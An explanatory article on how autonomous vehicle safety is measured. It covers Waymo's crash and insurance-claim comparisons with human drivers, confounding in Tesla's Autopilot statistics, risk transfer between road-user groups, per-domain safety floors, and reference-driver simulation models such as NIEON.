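The 1.645 limits the chance of finding an improvement that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate it. The required mileage depends on the square of the gap between the two rates, so a large advantage is much easier to demonstrate. For a fleet 80% safer, a direct Poisson calculation gives roughly 580 million miles. Less serious outcomes are more common and need less driving. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

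Kalra and Paddock of RAND concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe through test driving alone before putting them on sale. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. RAND's estimates of how many years the driving would take are therefore out of date, but its conclusion about what a company can prove before release still holds. Waymo collected most of those miles while running a commercial service, so the public was exposed to whatever risk there was while the company gathered the evidence.

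The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay fixed, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a discussion among safety engineers quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Both have changed at Waymo.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are its results for all five areas together:

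| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. The Insurance Institute put the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, and Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the institute's data validated Waymo's earlier result of a 79% reduction over 56.7 million miles.

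The two methods count injuries differently but find about the same ratio between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers, because each treats the two sides roughly alike. The injury rate for Waymo's vehicles on the company's own page is about 2.4 times the rate in the institute's study, and the page's rate for human drivers is about 2.5 times the study's. Waymo counts nearly every alleged injury and adds an allowance for injuries that human drivers never report, while Teoh and colleagues did neither. The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage, so that part of the agreement is not independent.

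Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The Poisson interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably at least 85%. Waymo needs a police report to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get one in time, so the count may be missing a few.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal reports through 2024, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in their study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance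 of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

At that same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and a fleet could have had no more than one to be clearly below that rate. Waymo's nearly 275 million miles therefore do not settle whether its fatal crash rate is lower than the human one. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways. Waymo also simulated reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulation is the company's own, and it could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

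### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data do not depend on which crashes people report to the police. Third-party liability claims come from people who think the insured party owes them money, so these claims tend to involve crashes in which the insured car was at fault.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarises a study of Waymo's insurance claims by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same areas. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

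With only two injury claims, the estimate is imprecise. A 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 claims. The upper end of the interval for two events is 7.2, so the true reduction could be as small as 71%, which would still be a big improvement.

Jang mainly studies what an insurer should charge when Waymo enters a new city. Insurers usually blend a place's own record with the average for all places, and they give the local record more weight as it grows. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang calculated that a city's own record should get a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Part of the problem is that the record pools many software releases, which Jang treats as different risks.

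Waymo answers that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology, even from different manufacturers, and that its recent miles dominate the total. The second point is strong, since more than a third of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. It applies less well to the Insurance Institute's study, whose data end in 2024, because Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its miles after that.

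### Choosing the humans

**Average or unimpaired drivers.** The benchmarks above include people who were drunk, tired or texting. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to compare a machine with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive, but that a rate below the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo uses an attentive driver as the comparison for individual crashes, but it doesn't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

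A rough limit is possible, though. Kalra and Paddock cite official figures that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If those shares applied to all crashes and never overlapped, removing these crashes but keeping the miles those drivers drove would lower the human rate from 4.06 to about 1.9 and raise Waymo's relative risk from 0.32 to 0.68. These assumptions probably make human drivers look safer than they are. The official figures surely miss some distraction, so this isn't a strict upper limit, but impaired drivers alone are unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage.

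Waymo's cars are new, and many other cars on the road are old and lack features such as automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re therefore made a second comparison, with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

Teoh and colleagues left freeways, which accounted for 22% of human crashes, out of the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars weren't using them yet. They could not match the remaining roads as closely. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can say how much this difference affects the comparison.

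Waymo also weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, so this raises the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's figure is 1.27. The allowance for unreported injuries would raise the institute's figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, since the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself.

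Waymo's choice is easier to defend, because a taxi in central San Francisco should be compared with other drivers there. But a critic who distrusts that choice can compare Waymo's own injury rate for the area, 0.67, with the institute's rate of 1.27. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because Waymo's rate includes alleged injuries and the institute's includes only those recorded by police. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower, compared with 90% lower under its own method.

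Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human benchmark to account for them. The 32% is a national estimate, and the company acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction in injury crashes would drop from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and also shows an 82% reduction.

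**All crashes or only at-fault ones.** Both Waymo and the institute count every crash, including those in which someone drives into a stationary robotaxi. The human figures include blameless drivers too. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If each human crash has one driver mainly to blame, the matching human rate is about 2.3, and the relative risk falls to about 0.09. But the judgements of blame rely on the companies' descriptions, and counting only at-fault crashes would leave out any in which a robotaxi's odd but lawful behaviour helped cause somebody else's mistake. Counting every crash is therefore the safer way to measure total harm.

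### Objections to Waymo's method

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven too little. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, the group noted that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023 and that Waymo's whole history amounted to about 0.004% of that. As a statistical point, this is wrong. Waymo replies that the precision of the comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller group. In its example, which uses 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million of its own miles, increasing the human mileage beyond about 100 million hardly changes the interval. The objection is stronger as a point about coverage. Waymo's miles come from a handful of cities without appreciable snow, so no amount of driving in Phoenix would show how the cars handle a Minneapolis winter.

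A better objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 81% of the empty cars were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. In that comparison, about 28% of all driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 44% of those in which the driverless car was occupied and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Applying the injury rate for occupied cars to all of Waymo's crashes would lower the institute's 81% reduction in injury crashes to roughly 71%.

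Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, not just people in its car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. It argues that empty seats can't explain the result because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. That is convincing for crashes as a whole, but the injury figure still includes some benefit from empty seats. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk can fairly count as a public benefit, unless robotaxis increase traffic.

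Waymo says that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. By its own numbers, the margin is wider where its cars replace human driving, because at a relative risk of 0.18, each human mile would have to become more than five robotaxi miles before crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride or a walk replaces no human driving, so every mile adds some risk.

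Waymo also assesses its own safety record. It publishes the identifying number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check its selection against the federal file, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data leave out such vehicles too. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if a robotaxi made a cyclist swerve into a parked van, the injury would not appear in the rate.

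Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, said in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) that crash data can miss unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, and gave the recent robotaxi gridlock in San Francisco as an example. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child likewise adds to the miles used to calculate the crash rate without adding to the crashes.

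## What an average can hide

A fleet's crash rate combines harm to different people, on different roads, under different versions of the software. Waymo's overall rate is far below that of human drivers, but an overall rate can fall while one group's risk rises, or for reasons unrelated to how well the software drives.

### Fewer deaths, different victims

A risk transfer is a change that lowers total harm but raises the harm to some group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a fall in total deaths is necessary but not sufficient, and use hypothetical cases to show why. In one, driverless cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group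 are much safer in the stop-sign case, so the objection there is to the lawbreaking, not to a risk transfer.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman presents two extreme thought experiments using American figures. In one, driverless cars replace all human drivers and deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. In the other, people inside the cars face no risk, but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level of 7,522.

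| Deaths per year | Today | All victims are children in crosswalks | Pedestrian deaths triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,522 | 10,000 | 22,566 |
| Everyone else | 32,478 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40,000 | 10,000 | 22,566 |
| Relative risk, everyone | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Relative risk, pedestrians | 1 | 1.33 | 3.00 |

Both cases satisfy positive risk balance, since the total falls. The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

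overall relative risk = Σ (group's share of today's deaths × group's relative risk)

Pedestrians account for about 19% of traffic deaths, so if their risk tripled, their deaths would equal only about 56% of the original total. If everyone else became 80% safer, pedestrian deaths could more than quadruple before total deaths rose. A smaller group's risk could increase by an even larger factor without raising the total.

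There is little real evidence of risk transfer. Koopman and Widen, in their paper on redefining safety, note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so robotaxis there meet more fire engines. Without a count of those encounters, nobody can say whether the cars perform worse there or just have more chances to get in the way.

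Crash rates leave out some transferred risk. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that held up an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting in Austin, until a police officer climbed in and moved it. If a patient had died because of the delay, Waymo's crash rate would have stayed the same. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that human drivers are a safeguard as well as a danger, because they notice when a passenger has passed out or a teenager is hanging out of a window.

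### Autopilot and the easier roads

Confounding occurs when two groups differ in some way besides the one under study, and that difference affects the result. In a clear case, Tesla's safety reports gave crash rates for cars using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Noah Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined the reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average.

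Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, which are safer per mile. In a study that recorded people's everyday trips, freeways accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles. A larger national study found that drivers did 28% of their driving on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, used these figures to estimate what both Tesla crash rates would have been with the national mix of roads.

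For early 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. If f is the rate on freeways, then

23.9 = f × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01), so f ≈ 22.32

adjusted rate = 22.32 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) ≈ 38.6

The same steps barely change the rate without Autopilot, because those miles already had nearly the national mix.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Safety features only | Autopilot's difference |
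|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2019, reported | 32.6 | 47.6 | 32% lower |
| Last quarter of 2019, adjusted | 52.6 | 48.3 | 9% higher |
| First quarter of 2021, reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% lower |
| First quarter of 2021, adjusted | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% lower |
| Average of 11 quarters, reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% lower |
| Average of 11 quarters, adjusted | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% lower |

In two of the 11 quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

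Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and few were young drivers, who crash most. Matching their ages to those of all licensed American drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment affects both columns equally, so it doesn't change the comparison between them, but it matters when comparing Teslas with the general public.

The 10% is a rough estimate. The freeway shares come from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, much of it around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that Tesla drivers' crashes follow the national pattern. But the adjustment is large enough to show that most of the 43% came from differences between roads.

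In 2017 NHTSA reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* describes how researchers sued for the underlying data, repeated the analysis and concluded that the claim was not well-founded. They objected to the mileage figures.

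### Better brakes and a worse driver

Suppose older cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Adding automatic emergency braking cuts this to 80, and then switching on a computer driver raises it to 90. The manufacturer can truthfully report 10% fewer crashes than the older cars, even though its computer driver crashes 12.5% more often than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety gained from one technology offsets the harm added by another.

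Koopman and Widen suggest that this has happened, and cite Goodall as finding 11% more crashes with an automation feature on than off. They misread his study, in which the 11% is an adjustment for drivers' ages. Goodall found 10% fewer crashes on average with Autopilot on than off, so his study is not evidence of a risk subsidy.

In January 2023, Tesla stopped reporting separate crash rates for driving with and without active safety features, and instead gave a single rate for all driving without Autopilot. Goodall (2023) compared the two versions in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*. For early 2021, the old reports gave 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6. Tesla also revised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 21.6. Autopilot's apparent advantage therefore grew from 51% over driving with the safety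 features to 79% over all driving without Autopilot, for a quarter that had ended almost two years earlier.

If most drivers left the safety features on, the combined rate should have been close to 48.8. An inspection of cars at dealerships found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on, and Tesla's automatic braking turns on at the start of every drive. Goodall considered several explanations but could not settle on one. If the new baseline consists mostly of driving without these features, part of the benefit attributed to Autopilot comes from automatic braking.

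This objection applies much less to Waymo's advantage. When Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people, the reduction in claims shrank by only about two percentage points.

### One fault in every car

Poisson intervals assume that crashes happen independently. That is nearly true of human drivers, but a fleet that shares software can suffer a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event affects many cars at once. Koopman and Widen give the example of a defective update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. A power cut that turns off traffic signals could also affect hundreds of cars at the same time.

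Robotaxi fleets have already had failures that affected several cars at around the same time, though no cluster of severe crashes is known. Large numbers of robotaxis stopped on a San Francisco street when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network. Others have stalled during power cuts. Seven Waymo cars drove into freeway work zones on the same day in May 2026.

If crashes come in batches of m, the margin of error grows by a factor of √m. The margin on the Insurance Institute's count of 64 Waymo crashes is about 25% if the crashes were independent, but about 49% if they came in batches of four. Those crashes were spread over four years and four cities, so the published interval is probably about right as a description of the past.

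A batch that has not happened yet is a harder problem. Imagine a fault that occurs once every 500 million miles on average and causes 100 serious-injury crashes in a day. It would add 0.2 such crashes per million miles, about as many as human drivers have from all causes. A fleet that had driven 271 million miles, as Waymo's has, would have a 58% chance of never having encountered the fault (e^(−271/500) ≈ 0.58). Its record would then look excellent, and an interval calculated from that record would not reflect the danger. Sending each update to a few cars first would limit the damage from bad software, but not from a power cut.

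### New software and easy miles

Pooling software versions can conceal a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 190 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, then 10 million miles on an update with 4.5 per million. The updated version's crash rate is higher than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. But with 114 crashes before the update and 45 after it, the pooled rate is about 0.8 per million, still 79% below the benchmark. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, a fleet would cover those 10 million miles in less than three weeks. Goodall similarly points out that Tesla's quarterly figures cannot be treated as repeated measurements of one system, because the mix of cars and software changes.

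Pooling data from different types of road can make a fleet seem to have become a better driver when it has only shifted its driving to safer roads. In the national data Goodall used, drivers had 776 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles off the freeway and 386 on it. If a fleet's crashes followed the same pattern, shifting half its driving from city streets to freeways would cut its crash rate by a quarter. The gap between roads can be wider for deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a roughly fivefold difference in Pennsylvania between the safest type of road and the most dangerous.

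The remedy is to compare crash rates under similar conditions. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, published separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, broken down by crash severity and type. Analysts can use these to check whether a fleet has a lower crash rate than human drivers on each kind of road before combining the results.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

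Police and hospitals already record whether a victim was on foot, but a learned system can also fail on a group that nobody has thought to record. In 2020, in work on medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification. As *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, a model can be highly accurate overall and still consistently fail on a medically important minority of cases, such as a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

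Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, 20 of them of a rare type. A program that finds 95% of the common cancers and none of the rare ones finds 931 of the 1,000, or 93%. Somebody has to label the 20 rare cases separately to discover that the program misses all of them.

Later work has found similar gaps in other classifiers. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) tested programs that detect fake news on Chinese social media. One averaged 88.65% accuracy but was right on 97.37% of military stories and only 75.00% of science stories. Two others had nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy in their weakest subjects differed by 2.7 points.

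Errors can also cancel out in an average. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns research using synthetic samples in place of people, points out that such a sample can match a population's average and be wrong about every group within it. If a population has equal numbers of young and old people, and half of each group supports a policy, a simulation that gives 60% for the young and 40% for the old still gets the total right.

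Researchers are trying to automatically find groups that a model serves poorly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares a program that does this with the standard practice of splitting patients by recorded details such as age and sex. Finding a gap in performance doesn't reveal its cause, though. For example, a pedestrian detector might do badly in one district because of the street lighting there. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) argues that retraining a model around the groups where a gap appeared may make matters worse if those groups are only loosely related to the cause.

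### Floors beneath the average

The mildest fix is to publish the result for the worst-off group alongside the average. A stronger one is to set a minimum level of performance and fail any system that falls below it for any group or condition.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by 14 experts convened by the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Less pollution or congestion would not excuse an increase in physical harm. The recommendation applies to each new model or update separately, so results from different software versions cannot be pooled. The report also recommends comparing automated cars with conventional cars that have the same safety features, which would reveal any added risk from automation that those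 features had offset.

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly injured in traffic, proposed what its *Safety First, Always* calls the Gain and Guard Rule. The rule sets two conditions for full commercial deployment. The gain is that a system must have at least ten times fewer deaths, injuries and crashes per mile than human drivers, averaged across all the domains where it has permission to operate. The guard is that none of these rates may be higher than the human rate in any single domain. Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, explained in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that the guard stops a company from using good results in some areas to make up for unacceptable ones elsewhere.

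Andrew Miller, who advised on the framework, wrote in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that at least one company had already reached the tenfold level, citing Waymo. Waymo has reached it only for serious-injury crashes, where a 95% reduction means about 20 times fewer. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes means only 5.6 times fewer. The rule as written requires a tenfold improvement in both, so Waymo would not yet qualify for full deployment. It could still operate in supervised stages, for which the framework suggests thresholds of two and four times safer.

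The guard also protects places and conditions rather than people. On its own, it would allow pedestrian deaths to triple in every domain as long as total deaths did not rise in any. The gain rules that case out, because tripled pedestrian deaths alone would keep the total above half of today's level. But deaths in a group that accounts for 2% of today's total could triple while the total still fell tenfold. The framework covers part of this gap by requiring that cars detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. The European recommendation has the opposite gap, since it would let a car be more dangerous at night as long as each category of road user was safer overall. To prevent both problems, a regulator would need a floor for each domain and a floor for each group of people.

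Koopman would add further requirements, such as obeying traffic law, and insist that a system meet all of them. He rejects weighting each kind of harm and adding up the results, because somebody would then have to decide how many passengers' lives offset a pedestrian's. He sensibly keeps the overall crash rate as one of the requirements. If every car in a city drove like a typical 18-year-old, a regulator might find no specific fault to justify a recall, but the roads would be more dangerous.

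### The cost of each guarantee

Each minimum safety standard needs its own evidence. If Waymo's 271 million miles were divided equally among 50 combinations of place, road and weather, each would have about 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.1 serious-injury crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 32% chance of recording none, so a record without such crashes would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. The Austin figures are also weak evidence because they include only two crashes.

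Small samples also produce false alarms. Suppose human drivers would have an average of one serious crash in each of the 50 conditions, and a fleet is five times safer than people in all of them. The fleet has only a 1.8% chance of two or more crashes in any particular condition, but a 59% chance of two or more in at least one of the 50. A regulator who applied the guard to the raw counts would probably find a condition in which the fleet looked at least twice as dangerous as people.

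Chance can also make a system look better than it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes image classifiers checked on a minority group with only two examples. Researchers who try enough settings may choose a model that gets both right by luck but does badly on new cases.

The effect of a "never worse" rule therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company must prove that its cars are no worse in each condition, a safe system may wait years for permission. If a regulator must prove that they are worse, a dangerous system may operate for years in conditions where it rarely drives. Miller warned in Changing Lanes of similar failures in both directions, and suggested that states agree in advance on a common list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each. The states would judge performance in each domain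 by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead of deaths.

Differences in safety are much easier to detect by counting injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. In the same 5.4 million miles, human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes and a fleet with Waymo's average rate would have about four, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But injury crashes are a useful substitute only if they are a fair guide to deaths. A fault that rarely hurts anyone but usually kills when it does would barely change the injury rate, so regulators would have to look for it with tests and engineering analysis.

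### Who should get a guarantee

A regulator cannot guarantee performance for every subgroup, so it has to choose which ones to assess. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends defining subgroups before looking at the results and choosing them according to the decision at stake. This prevents a company from choosing categories that hide its failures, and a critic from searching through hundreds of categories to find one where the system performs badly.

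People who bear the risk without choosing it or gaining from it, such as pedestrians who never ride in robotaxis, have the strongest claim to protection. Koopman and Widen also list children, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin, among others. Some of these groups are too small to protect by relying on crash statistics, but a company can test directly whether its cars detect a wheelchair or a worker in unusual clothing. Such tests can support a guarantee that would take decades to verify from crashes.

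Whether to accept a net gain that leaves a group worse off is a moral question. Koopman and Widen quote an earlier example from Goodall, in which a vehicle "kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 additional pedestrians". The case for accepting it is that 900 more people survive. The 1,000 occupants have as strong a claim to their lives as the 100 pedestrians, and they would die if the vehicle were kept off the road. Today's distribution of risk has no special moral standing either, since it results partly from how people happen to drive. Delaying deployment also leads to deaths. RAND researchers calculated in 2017 that deploying cars only somewhat safer than human drivers would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for a 75% or 90% improvement.

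The case against judging self-driving cars by their overall record is that they kill different people from the ones they save. The European experts base their recommendations partly on human dignity, which they take to mean that nobody's basic rights, including life, may be sacrificed for other social goods. On this view, a company may not justify a new danger to pedestrians by showing that its passengers gain more than the pedestrians lose. The experts also suggest that the cars could reduce existing inequalities, for instance by giving cyclists more room, provided that the harm to other road users doesn't rise above its current level.

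Whether the change is acceptable depends largely on whether the same people get the benefits and the risks. If everyone rode and walked about equally, each person's total risk of death would fall, and most would have reason to accept the change even though walking had become more dangerous. This argument fails in Koopman's version, where the riders are rich and the pedestrians are not. Shifting risk from riders to pedestrians would need a justification that the pedestrians could accept, and compensating their families after a death is a poor substitute for that justification.

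The company can often avoid this choice by fixing the fault that endangers the smaller group while keeping the gain for everyone else. But sometimes protecting the smaller group will lead to more deaths overall. Suppose cars had to drive more cautiously to bring pedestrians back to their old level of risk, and this reduced the number of occupants saved from 1,000 to 800. The guarantee would save 100 pedestrians, but 200 more occupants would die. Defenders of an absolute floor have to accept those 100 additional deaths overall, while people who reject it have to explain to the pedestrians why they should bear the added risk.

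## Judging one crash against a reference driver

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to find out whether a car should have stopped for one particular child, which a crash rate cannot show. They rerun the event on a computer, replacing the original driver with a reference driver, a defined model of a careful, attentive person.

Engineers first reconstruct the crash. A robotaxi's logs record where everybody was and how fast they were moving, while for an ordinary crash engineers have to infer this from police reports, photographs and witnesses. An analyst then determines when the danger became perceptible, because the reference driver's reaction time starts then. In the simulation, the reference driver brakes or swerves while everyone else moves as they did in the real event. Engineers compare the simulated outcome with the system's, looking at whether there was contact and at what speed.

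### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one changes course.

Older models gave drivers fixed reaction times. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) quotes an influential set: about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion. But people react faster when the situation is more urgent. In tests of how quickly people respond to a braking car ahead, average times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the gap between the cars explained 88% of the variation between studies.

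NIEON's reaction time therefore depends on the situation. The model driver starts with an expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep going, and acts once enough surprising evidence has built up against it. In practice, an analyst marks when that evidence begins and when it is complete. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and Waymo fitted a straight line to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road:

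response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up is shorter and the response quicker when a child appears suddenly than when a car creeps out of a side road.

The braking that follows is always the same. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) based its values on human braking in emergencies. Deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ and reaches its maximum of 8.3 m/s², about 85% of gravitational acceleration, in 0.28 seconds. The simulation also tests swerving left and right and keeps the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose one. The paper describes NIEON as an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

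### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways at Level 3, where a person must take over on request. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The system must also not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

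To help decide what is preventable, the regulation's guidance includes a simple driver model for three situations: a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead pulling out and revealing an obstacle, and a vehicle ahead braking. In a cut-in, the modelled driver starts to react when the other vehicle has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

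| | NIEON | Regulation 157 model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | An analyst's judgement | A measured threshold |
| Time until braking starts | Depends on the situation | 1.15 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.28 s | 0.6 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.3 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) |
| Can swerve | Yes | No |
| Braking distance from 17 mph | 4.5 m | 6.0 m |

A regulator can check the UN model with simple measurements of distance and time, but the model reacts no faster to a violent cut-in than to a slow one. NIEON accounts for that difference but requires an analyst's judgement. Neither model establishes what a good driver can do. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, still list quantifying the collisions that a competent driver can prevent as "an important research topic".

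### Thirteen thousand staged conflicts

Waymo also uses NIEON to test software before it carries passengers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that preceded driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. They covered more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In each scenario, someone does something surprising, such as jumping off the back of a double-parked truck, and the car has to respond urgently.

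Waymo's staff acted out many of these scenes on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would have been in danger. The simulator then fed the recorded sensor data to the new software. Engineers created other scenes entirely by computer. They favoured conflicts that a quick reference driver would avoid and a slow one would not, because conflicts that all drivers or no drivers can avoid are of little use for judging the software. To check the simulator, they repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with a real car and soft mannequins, and required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happened there.

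Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to match or beat NIEON in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number of events likely to cause serious injury. It also had to do this for vehicles as a whole, and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. Waymo reported a pass but no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software beat NIEON comfortably or barely matched it.

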